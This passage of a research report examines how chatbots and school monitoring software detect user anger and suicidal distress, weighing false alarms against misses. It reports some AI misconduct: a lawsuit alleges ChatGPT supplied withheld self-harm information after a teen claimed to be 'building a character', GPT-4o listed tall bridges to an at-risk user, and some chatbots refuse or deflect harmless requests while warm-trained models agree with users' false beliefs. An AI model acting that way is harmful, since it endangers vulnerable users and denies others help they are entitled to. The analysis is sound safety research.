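Reporting errors separately for each group can reveal a problem that averages hide, though it doesn't correct the problem. On all the tweets in Dorn and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini had an average precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.70. On the AAVE-dense tweets, the figures were nearly the same, at 0.57 and 0.69. The problem with AAVE appeared only when the researchers separated anger from the other emotions and false alarms from misses, so splitting the results by dialect alone would not have revealed it.

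A system can also decline to guess. *Nek Minit* (2025) tested whether models could explain sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, and let them answer that they needed more context. But every test example was sarcastic, so declining always counted as a failure, and the test couldn't measure whether models decline when they should. Declining would reduce the difference in errors between groups only if the system did it more often on the messages it misreads, but a model may mistake banter for anger with high confidence.

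An assistant can more safely decline to guess about anger than about distress. It can carry on as normal when it is unsure whether "You're a fool" is hostile, and little is lost. But if it is unsure whether someone is in danger, carrying on has the same effect as missing the danger, so it would do better to ask.

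## What deployed systems have recorded

Companies that run chat assistants see far more people in distress than any study could recruit. They have published figures on how common signs of a crisis are and how well their models respond, but almost nothing on how often their detectors are wrong. The best outside record of false alarms comes from software that monitors schoolchildren.

### How ChatGPT handles apparent distress

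Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained the models behind ChatGPT to withhold instructions for self-harm and reply supportively, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The models also direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline. Separate classifiers block replies that break OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI acknowledged that both ChatGPT's training and its classifiers sometimes fail. The training can become less effective in long conversations, so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. The classifiers had also let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. OpenAI gave no figures for either problem.

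The company also described a danger that ChatGPT might not recognise. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with them. A detector for sadness or despair would find neither in such a message.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that when ChatGPT detected signs of "acute distress", it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

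By the end of that month OpenAI was testing the system with a broader trigger. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that it might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary. The Decoder pointed out that this went further than the original announcement.

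The broader trigger makes the router's accuracy harder to define. Someone calmly choosing music for a grandparent's funeral is discussing an emotional topic but is not in acute distress. Rerouting that message would be correct under Turley's description but a false alarm under the earlier one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the router switches models or how often those switches are correct.

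Many paying users were furious, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user on OpenAI's forum objected that ChatGPT moved messages to another model without notice, and asked for a way to opt out. Turley had said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user found that hovering over a small icon in the desktop version also revealed the switch.

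These complaints are weak evidence about false alarms. A user in real distress might be just as annoyed to lose a familiar model mid-conversation, and people who didn't notice or didn't mind had no reason to post. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one of the models that users wanted to keep, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Notes carried between conversations

Rerouting helps only if the current conversation contains a warning sign. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

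Suppose the user with the resignation message had told ChatGPT the night before that they were giving away their belongings and wouldn't need a salary much longer. If the assistant had a note about that conversation, it should treat "im so done wiht this place" as much more worrying.

OpenAI tested the updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies improved by 50%. When the signs were spread across separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

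The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality average is compatible with very different error rates. If 66% of the scores were 4 and the rest were 5, the average would be 4.34, and the errors might be trivial. It would be the same if 83.5% of the scores were 5 and the rest were 1, but then about one summary in six would be badly wrong. OpenAI did not publish the spread of scores or say who or what assigned them.

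Both averages also cover only the summaries that ChatGPT's systems wrote, so they don't measure how many users in danger had no summary, or how many summaries described people who were never in danger. A false summary could last longer than an ordinary misreading. If it recorded that a user had considered an overdose, when the user had been asking about a friend, it could affect replies in later conversations unrelated to the friend.

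OpenAI checked whether the notes made ordinary chats worse. Replies with and without them were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference. This is some evidence that the notes don't cause general overcaution, but a large share of the notes could be false and still affect too few ordinary chats to change the average.

### Alerts to parents and friends

The remaining stage is alerting another person. Since September 2025, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have been able to receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false, because it considered alerting a parent better than staying silent.

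OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extended alerts to adults who opt in:

1. The user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
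4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It contains no chat transcript.

Human review should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch cases the automated system misses, because reviewers see only the cases the system passes to them.

A detector also can't alert a contact whom the user never named. When NPR looked for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature in September 2026, the reporter, who already used ChatGPT, had never seen a notice about it. Neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague then created a new account, and nothing during sign-up mentioned the feature. When she asked the chatbot about it aloud, it first suggested that she might be thinking of another app, then confirmed that the feature existed once the reporter corrected it.

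This was an informal check on a handful of people, and the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, which the colleague was using. OpenAI told NPR that there had been "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Its spokesperson said ChatGPT may suggest signing up when someone who is typing seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be better to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. If ChatGPT offers it only in a crisis, it has to detect a user once before they can enrol, and the contact still has to accept before any alert can go out.

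### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculated that 0.15% would be more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users.

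Such estimates depend on how accurately OpenAI identifies the conversations. If $p$ is the true share of users with these indicators, the share that a detector flags is

$$p_{\text{flagged}} = p \times \text{recall} + (1 - p) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

If the 0.15% were the uncorrected share of users flagged by a detector that found half of the true cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 0.30%. If the detector found every case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true share would be 0.05%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but it hasn't published the figures others would need to do the same. It warned that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers and that its estimates may change materially.

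The 0.15% figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it excludes people who only hint at suicide or who wish they were dead but have no plan. OpenAI used a wider definition for individual messages and estimated that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It estimated that 0.01% of messages contain indicators of psychosis or mania.

Neither estimate includes people who are suicidal but don't write about it. Glasner and colleagues' results for the chatbot Sona suggest that this group could be large. The 0.15% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of users who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intentions in a week.

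### Why compliance scores don't measure detection

The most prominent figures in OpenAI's October 2025 announcement measured how well a model's replies complied with the company's rules. An automated grader judged the replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each of three subjects.

| Subject of the conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
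| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The 91% is a score for ChatGPT's replies, not the share of suicidal users it recognises. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the psychosis and emotional reliance scores in more detail, a reply passes if it contains nothing that the relevant policy disallows. A model could therefore overlook a user's delusion and still pass with a bland, harmless answer, or recognise the delusion and fail because it said something disallowed about it.

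The tests also consist of conversations that OpenAI chose because they were challenging. The tests can't measure how often ChatGPT treats harmless conversations, such as requests for help with a crime novel, as dangerous.

OpenAI's choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the August model's score by design. A different model of the same overall quality would probably have made some of its mistakes on other cases, and so scored higher on this set. This selection may explain some of the rise from 27% to 92%, though there is other evidence of real progress. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 replies found between 39% and 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October model than from GPT-4o.

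These clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they had judged half of the replies desirable, chance would have produced 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. They were judging what ChatGPT should have said, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would agree on whether a user was in danger. Their disagreement limits what a compliance score can mean, because one clinician might think a reply is good and another think it poor, even if it passes the automated grader.

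OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its rules on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common in real use. The estimate has the advantage of covering ordinary conversations, but people or software first had to identify which ones were about suicide, and the 65% figure presumably excludes any they missed.

As of December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published precision or recall for the detectors behind rerouting, safety summaries or alerts. It said in a footnote to its October 2025 announcement that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it didn't say how many.

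The *First Amended Complaint* in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, cites OpenAI documentation as claiming that the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. OpenAI's moderation tool also did far worse at judging the level of risk in the Reddit posts that Krishnan and colleagues studied.

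### Claude's crisis banner

Anthropic uses a separate classifier to decide when to show Claude.ai users a banner with crisis resources. In December 2025, Anthropic described it as a small AI model that scans active conversations. The banner directs people to helplines in their own country, from a network covering more than 170 countries and territories.

The classifier deliberately flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts. According to its protocol for such conversations, Anthropic also wants to identify users who are asking how to help someone else. Showing the banner to a novelist who is drafting a suicide scene but is not suicidal is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, though it would be a false positive if the classifier were meant to detect only suicidal users.

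This is a reasonable choice for a banner, which takes only a moment of an untroubled user's attention. It also protects people who present their own plans as a story. The same classifier would be a poor basis for a more intrusive response, such as alerting a relative or refusing to send an email, because its precision at finding suicidal users could be low even if it worked exactly as Anthropic intended.

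Neither figure is public. The protocol states that Anthropic regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, but gives no results. Anthropic's published numbers, like OpenAI's, measure replies. The table shows how often three Claude models responded appropriately.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
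| Continuing real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, but the first two rows still show that a model that almost always responds well to an artificial message with an obvious warning sign can do much worse when the meaning emerges gradually, or when it has to choose between asking a question and offering a helpline. The last test is also hard because it includes replies from older models, some of them bad, which the tested model treats as its own and tends to stay consistent with.

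One of Anthropic's results is close to a false-alarm rate. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research, or about one in 1,300. This figure counts only refusals, which are an extreme overreaction. It excludes milder overreactions, such as answering a researcher's question and then urging them to call a helpline.

Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that assesses media and technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, and continued to do so when they pushed back or changed the subject. But it also found that, on sensitive topics more generally, Claude often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer the user to someone else. The testers were acting and knew what signals they were sending, so these results probably apply best to users who make their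 distress plain.

### School monitoring software

Thousands of school districts in the United States use software to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. Reporters can request the results under public records laws, whereas AI companies don't publish comparable records.

*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by Bryan and Lurye (2025), describes how Gaggle, a widely used product, works. It covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts. An algorithm looks for signs of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If the reviewers think the matter might be serious, the company alerts the school, and it phones officials if the danger seems imminent.

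The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle flagged to the school district in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the incidents, about one in six, came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

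So only a little over a third of the alerts were worth acting on, even though Gaggle's process includes human review before the school is notified. The figure doesn't transfer directly to distress detection, because the alerts covered other subjects too. Students in a photography class had to explain pictures that Gaggle had wrongly flagged for suspected nudity. The officials' judgements are imperfect, since a student may persuade a principal that a sincere message was a joke. But the officials could talk to the student, unlike an outside reader who labels an isolated text.

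Other districts' records are harder to interpret.

| District | Period | Alerts | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | Many serious, many false, with no overall count |
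| Owasso, Oklahoma | 1 school year | Close to 1,000, including 281 about suicide | The district doesn't track effectiveness |

The number of alerts is a poor guide to how many students are in trouble, because alert rates differ between districts far more than the students plausibly could. Polk County, with more than 100,000 students, received about one alert a year for every 800 students. In Vancouver, about one student in ten was the subject of an alert within a year, a rate roughly 80 times as high. Polk County's figure covers only alerts that reached its school safety programme, which may have been the more serious ones. The software's settings probably affect the rates too, and Lawrence adjusted its own to reduce false alarms.

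About one in four students at Vancouver's School of Arts and Academics, where students might be expected to write a lot of fiction, triggered an alert. That rate was well above the district's average. The principal's office called in one of these students to discuss a mildly violent scene in her short story.

Some alerts led to help. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling until an alert arrives, and that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. Florida law allows an involuntary examination only if a person poses a danger to themselves or others, so Polk County's 72 hospitalisations suggest that authorities saw a real risk in about one alert in seven, but they don't show that the examinations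 helped. An attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic.

Students also change what they write once they know about the monitoring. The Vancouver counsellor said that students find ways around the software after it flags them, which would make it miss more cases over time. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that someone would read the messages. Such an alert is reliable because the student intended it, but it is little evidence that the software can find students who want to stay hidden.

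False alarms can do serious harm when the response is severe. In Tennessee, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke about killing Mexicans, made to friends who had been teasing her about her tan. Police arrested her, even though human readers had opportunities to notice the context. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment, but state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police.

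The districts' figures don't include misses. To count those, a district would need to know about every student in danger whom the software didn't flag. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that such monitoring measurably reduces student suicides or violence, and they cite a 2023 RAND study that found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks.

### Misses alleged in court and reported in the press

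The most detailed accounts of ChatGPT failing people in danger are allegations made in lawsuits. According to the *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine case, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm before his death in April 2025. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

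If those figures are right, the classifier did flag him. A 90% threshold would have excluded 94% of the flagged messages, but 23 would still have crossed it, and one could have been enough to send the conversation to a human reviewer. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor began any emergency procedure, even after he described suicide attempts.

The replies quoted in the complaint also suggest that the model detected the danger. When Raine asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, it replied that what he described was suicidal ideation. On another occasion, it allegedly withheld information, then supplied it after he said he was "building a character". An assistant that drops a correct inference as soon as a user mentions fiction is easy to mislead, which is another reason for a banner like Claude's to appear for fiction too.

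OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides could be describing the conversations accurately, since ChatGPT could have suggested a helpline many times and also given replies it never should have. On either account, ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of suicidal thinking.

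In a lawsuit over the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, her mother argues that OpenAI's systems failed to flag conversations in which Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts for human review (Hamit, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, 2026). The complaint counts about 41 such occasions between January 2024 and July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The press accounts give no classifier scores, so they don't show whether the software missed the messages or detected them without passing them on. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

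A system can also detect danger without anyone else learning of it. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months before she died in February 2025. NPR reviewed nearly 1,800 pages of the conversation. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it, and her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. Trusted Contact did not exist then, and it would have required her to name someone. A psychologist told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

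Cases like these can't provide a miss rate. OpenAI faced 18 similar lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026, according to Hamit, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October. The number of lawsuits depends on which families found the conversations and decided to sue, and it leaves out people who came to no harm after a miss. To estimate the rate, clinicians would have to read a random sample of conversations that triggered no alert, as they did for the mental-health chatbot Ash. The sample would have to be very large, because only about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts.

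## Weighing false alarms against misses

How readily an assistant should react to signs of anger, drunkenness or distress depends on how common the state is and how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

### How many alarms are right

A detector's precision follows from its error rates and the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

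Suppose a detector checks a million users for signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) show such signs, the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's users in a given week. With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the detector finds 1,350 of these users and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so about 12% of its alarms are correct.

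| Base rate | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 150 | About 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 0.30% | 99% | 2,700 | 300 | 9,970 | 21% |

The recall and specificity here are assumptions. The base rate is also uncertain because it is a detector's estimate of what conversations contain, so the last two rows use a third of that rate and twice that rate. For a state this rare, precision depends far more on specificity than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 12% to 13%, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise it to 57%.

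OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A test that found every case would still have to clear more than 99.99% of healthy people for most of its alarms to be right.

Anger is more common, but its detectors are less accurate. If 10% of messages are angry and a classifier finds 80% of them, it would correctly flag 80 of every 1,000 messages. Dorn and colleagues measured one classifier's false positive rate at 25% on tweets in General American English (GAE) and 60% on tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). At those rates, it would also wrongly flag 225 of every 1,000 GAE messages, so 26% of its flags would be correct. It would wrongly flag 540 of every 1,000 AAVE messages, and 13% of its flags would be correct. If messages were flagged at random, 10%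 of the flags would be correct.

### When to act

Low precision doesn't by itself mean that an assistant should ignore an alarm, because a false alarm may cost little and a miss a great deal. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is in the state. Acting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of $(1 - p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$. Doing nothing risks a miss, with an expected cost of $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which rearranges to

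$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should act whenever the probability that the user is in danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. By that standard, the detector with 12% precision is useful even though most of its alarms are wrong. But 12% is an average over everyone it flags. Users who barely set off the alarm are less likely to be in danger than those with the highest scores, and some may be below 5%. The assistant therefore needs a probability for each user to apply the rule.

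In this formula, the harm from a miss is only the harm that acting would have prevented. If the response is a helpline number the user will never call, leaving it out does almost no harm, however much danger the user is in.

### Whether a model's probabilities can be trusted

A detector's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the messages it scores at 5% are real cases. Without calibration, the rule leads to bad decisions. Suppose a detector reports 10% for users whose true probability is 1%, and a miss is again 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. The assistant will act, although the expected harm from acting is about five times that from doing nothing.

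A detector calibrated on one set of messages may not be calibrated on another. If half of the messages in the first set show suicidal intent, a score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Among users with a base rate of 0.15%, the same evidence would imply a probability of only about 1.3%, which is below the 5% threshold.

LLMs can supply a probability in at least two ways. One is the probability the model assigns internally to its answer, such as "yes". The other is the confidence level it outputs when prompted for one. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be well calibrated on one but not on the other.

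In *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) asked seven openly available LLMs whether the main character in each of 4,731 short scenarios felt each of eight emotions, and compared the answers with the majority view of three readers. The models' internal confidence averaged between 92% and 99.8%, but only 71% to 84% of their answers were right. Answering "no" every time would have been right about 78% of the time, because the readers chose an average of only 1.77 of the eight emotions.

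This overconfidence matters for a 5% threshold. If a model gives a 97% probability that a user isn't distressed, the estimated chance of distress is only 3%, so the assistant does nothing. But if the model is wrong more often than its estimates imply, the true chance could easily be above the threshold.

Stated confidence, by contrast, was often too low. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, although 84% of its answers were right. Some of that gap may come from the question, which asked the model to rate from 1 to 5 how clear the clues were rather than how likely it was to be right. Mistral-Nemo's stated confidence was close to its accuracy, so poor calibration isn't inevitable. All seven models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

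To study uncertainty, Inoshita and colleagues tested whether LLMs' answers vary more on comments that divide human readers. They do, but only slightly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.24. A smaller model trained on the same readers' labels reached 0.47. The researchers then tried several ways to correct the LLMs' answers, and isotonic regression worked best. This method learns from labelled examples how often readers chose an emotion when the model gave it a particular score. It reduced the gap between the models' and readers' answers by 12% to 14% for three LLMs but slightly widened it for the fourth.

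Neither study covered drunkenness or suicidal distress. Both used labels assigned by readers, so they don't show how well calibrated the models are about what writers feel.

Overall calibration can also hide errors for particular groups. In the anger example, an alarm has a 26% chance of being right for a GAE message and a 13% chance for an AAVE message. If both groups send equally many messages, the pooled figure is about 17%. An assistant that uses the pooled figure and acts when the chance is above 15% would act on every alarm, although it shouldn't act on those for AAVE messages because their chance of being right is below 15%.

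### What a false alarm costs

Most of the evidence on how people experience unwanted safety responses comes from interviews. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used LLMs for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though a couple hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found the advice infantilising because he already knew he could see a doctor, and he began to wonder what the system would do with what he had told it.

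Another user was exploring the ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses, which she hadn't asked it to do. A woman with a disability objected to standard suggestions such as taking a walk outside. She also feared that contact with the 988 crisis line could lead to a police welfare check at her home, which made a helpline number a possible threat to her as well as unhelpful.

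These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often. When survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences. Some of the refusals were also justified. One interviewee was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right.

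A false alarm may also make people disclose less in future, which would increase later misses. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who mentions their distress for the first time and gets a standard helpline message may feel dismissed and not try again. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues similarly about abrupt refusals and lost trust. This effect is plausible, and consistent with the man's worry about how the system would use his words, but the papers offer arguments for it rather than measurements. An experiment could test it by randomly varying the response to ambiguous messages and comparing what users disclose in later conversations.

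People who have had recent mental health problems can be much more positive about referrals. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 such adults who had used AI for emotional support. Of those whom a chatbot had referred to crisis or professional help, 97.9% endorsed the referral. Many of these referrals were presumably appropriate, so the figure is little guide to how a calm user would react to one. People with more serious problems were also less likely to want a chatbot to escalate a crisis, so a user's objection to an intervention is poor evidence that the alarm was false.

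### Replies that become less accurate

A mistaken guess can affect the quality of an answer as well as its tone. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each of 1,664 test questions. The questions stayed the same, so a model unaffected by the remarks would have scored the same with and without them.

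Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six model versions tested. The largest drop was in the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, from 43% to 29%. That model sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering the medical question. These false alarms lowered its accuracy, but it is unclear from the study how much of the drop they caused. Desperate remarks reduced the model's medical accuracy the most.

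The emotional remarks also made all six versions less likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure and somewhat less likely to agree with users just to please them. The standard Llama model even did better at maths. An upset user may therefore get more honest answers to some questions even though answers to others get worse.

Other experiments suggest that the risk is greater in models trained to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five LLMs on conversations with replies rewritten in a warmer style. On questions with no personal remarks, the warm models made errors about 6.8 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but did not change significantly with anger or happiness. In another test, the warm models were more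 likely than the originals to agree with false beliefs that users stated. Warm models may therefore be most likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief about a medicine when that user is sad.

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is to blame. They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations without changing the tone, and scores fell about as much as after warm training. The conversations themselves, which were unlike the test questions, seem to have caused much of the damage. But Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of their larger models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, and those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. General damage from training also wouldn't obviously explain why the gap widened for sadness but not for anger.

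The two studies used different models, amounts of data and comparisons, so tone and training data could both matter. Neither tested the current leading models, in which these effects may be smaller. Still, developers shouldn't assume that switching to a gentler style is harmless when the user isn't sad.

### What a miss costs

Misses can be fatal, as the lawsuits against OpenAI allege. They are more likely when users express distress indirectly. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which tested mental health chatbots with simulated users, describes chatbots that recognised "I want to kill myself" but missed "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared". *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o replied with a list of bridges after a user mentioned losing their job and then asked about tall bridges.

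Most people who ask about tall bridges are probably tourists, photographers or students. Even when the user has mentioned losing a job, the probability of danger may be fairly low. But asking how the user is coping before answering does very little harm, and a list of bridges could contribute to a death, so asking is the better choice under the rule.

It is harder to show how much harm the usual responses prevent. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person grew frustrated with the advice and went to sleep. Varadarajan and colleagues detected no link between receiving a referral and contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link).

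The conversations may have done more good than the helpline numbers. In Ajmani and colleagues' study, 60% of respondents said they took a positive step afterwards, by using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to someone they knew. However, people whose crisis ended very badly could not respond, and the study had no comparison group, so some respondents might have taken the same step without a chatbot.

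Correctly detecting distress would be more valuable if chatbots responded to it better. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then kept refusing outside help. All 17 chatbots recommended help at first. After the refusals began, they urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of those replies. Someone who fears a police visit needs a different suggestion from someone who can't afford a therapist, and a chatbot can't tell which problem a user has without asking.

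### Different thresholds for different responses

A single threshold for "distressed" or "angry" makes little sense, because the harm from a false alarm or a miss depends on the response. The table applies the rule to the resignation message from the start of this report, to judge whether the user is too angry or drunk to make the decision. The ratios between the two harms are invented.

| Response | Main cost if the user is fine | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act above |
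|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether to send it now | A few seconds | 50 times | 2% |
| Use a gentler tone | Mild condescension, perhaps a less accurate answer | 10 times | 9% |
| Hold the email until morning | A missed deadline | 3 times | 25% |
| Refuse to send it | Loss of control over their own email | Equal | 50% |
| Tell a friend or relative | Exposure of a private decision | A quarter | 80% |

If the assistant estimated the probability at 15%, it should ask a question but not delay the email. Another developer might choose different ratios, and the right ones also depend on details. For example, delaying the email would do much less harm if the user could override the delay with one tap.

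If the danger were suicide, contacting another person could be justified at a much lower probability, because the possible harm is so much greater. But the contact must be able to help, and a frightening or hostile visit could make matters worse.

Joshi and colleagues recognised that a detector's purpose determines which errors matter. They argued that a system for finding potential criminals among drunk tweeters needs high precision because it would monitor so many people, while one for preventing regretted messages needs high recall. Prioritising recall is right for regretted messages if the system only shows a brief prompt, but precision also matters if it blocks the message.

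An assistant can also begin with an unobtrusive question and use the answer to decide whether a more intrusive response is justified. Users in Tang and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to check what they meant before refusing. One of the professionals described how clinicians ask about suicidal thoughts in stages, becoming more concerned if the person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a previous attempt.

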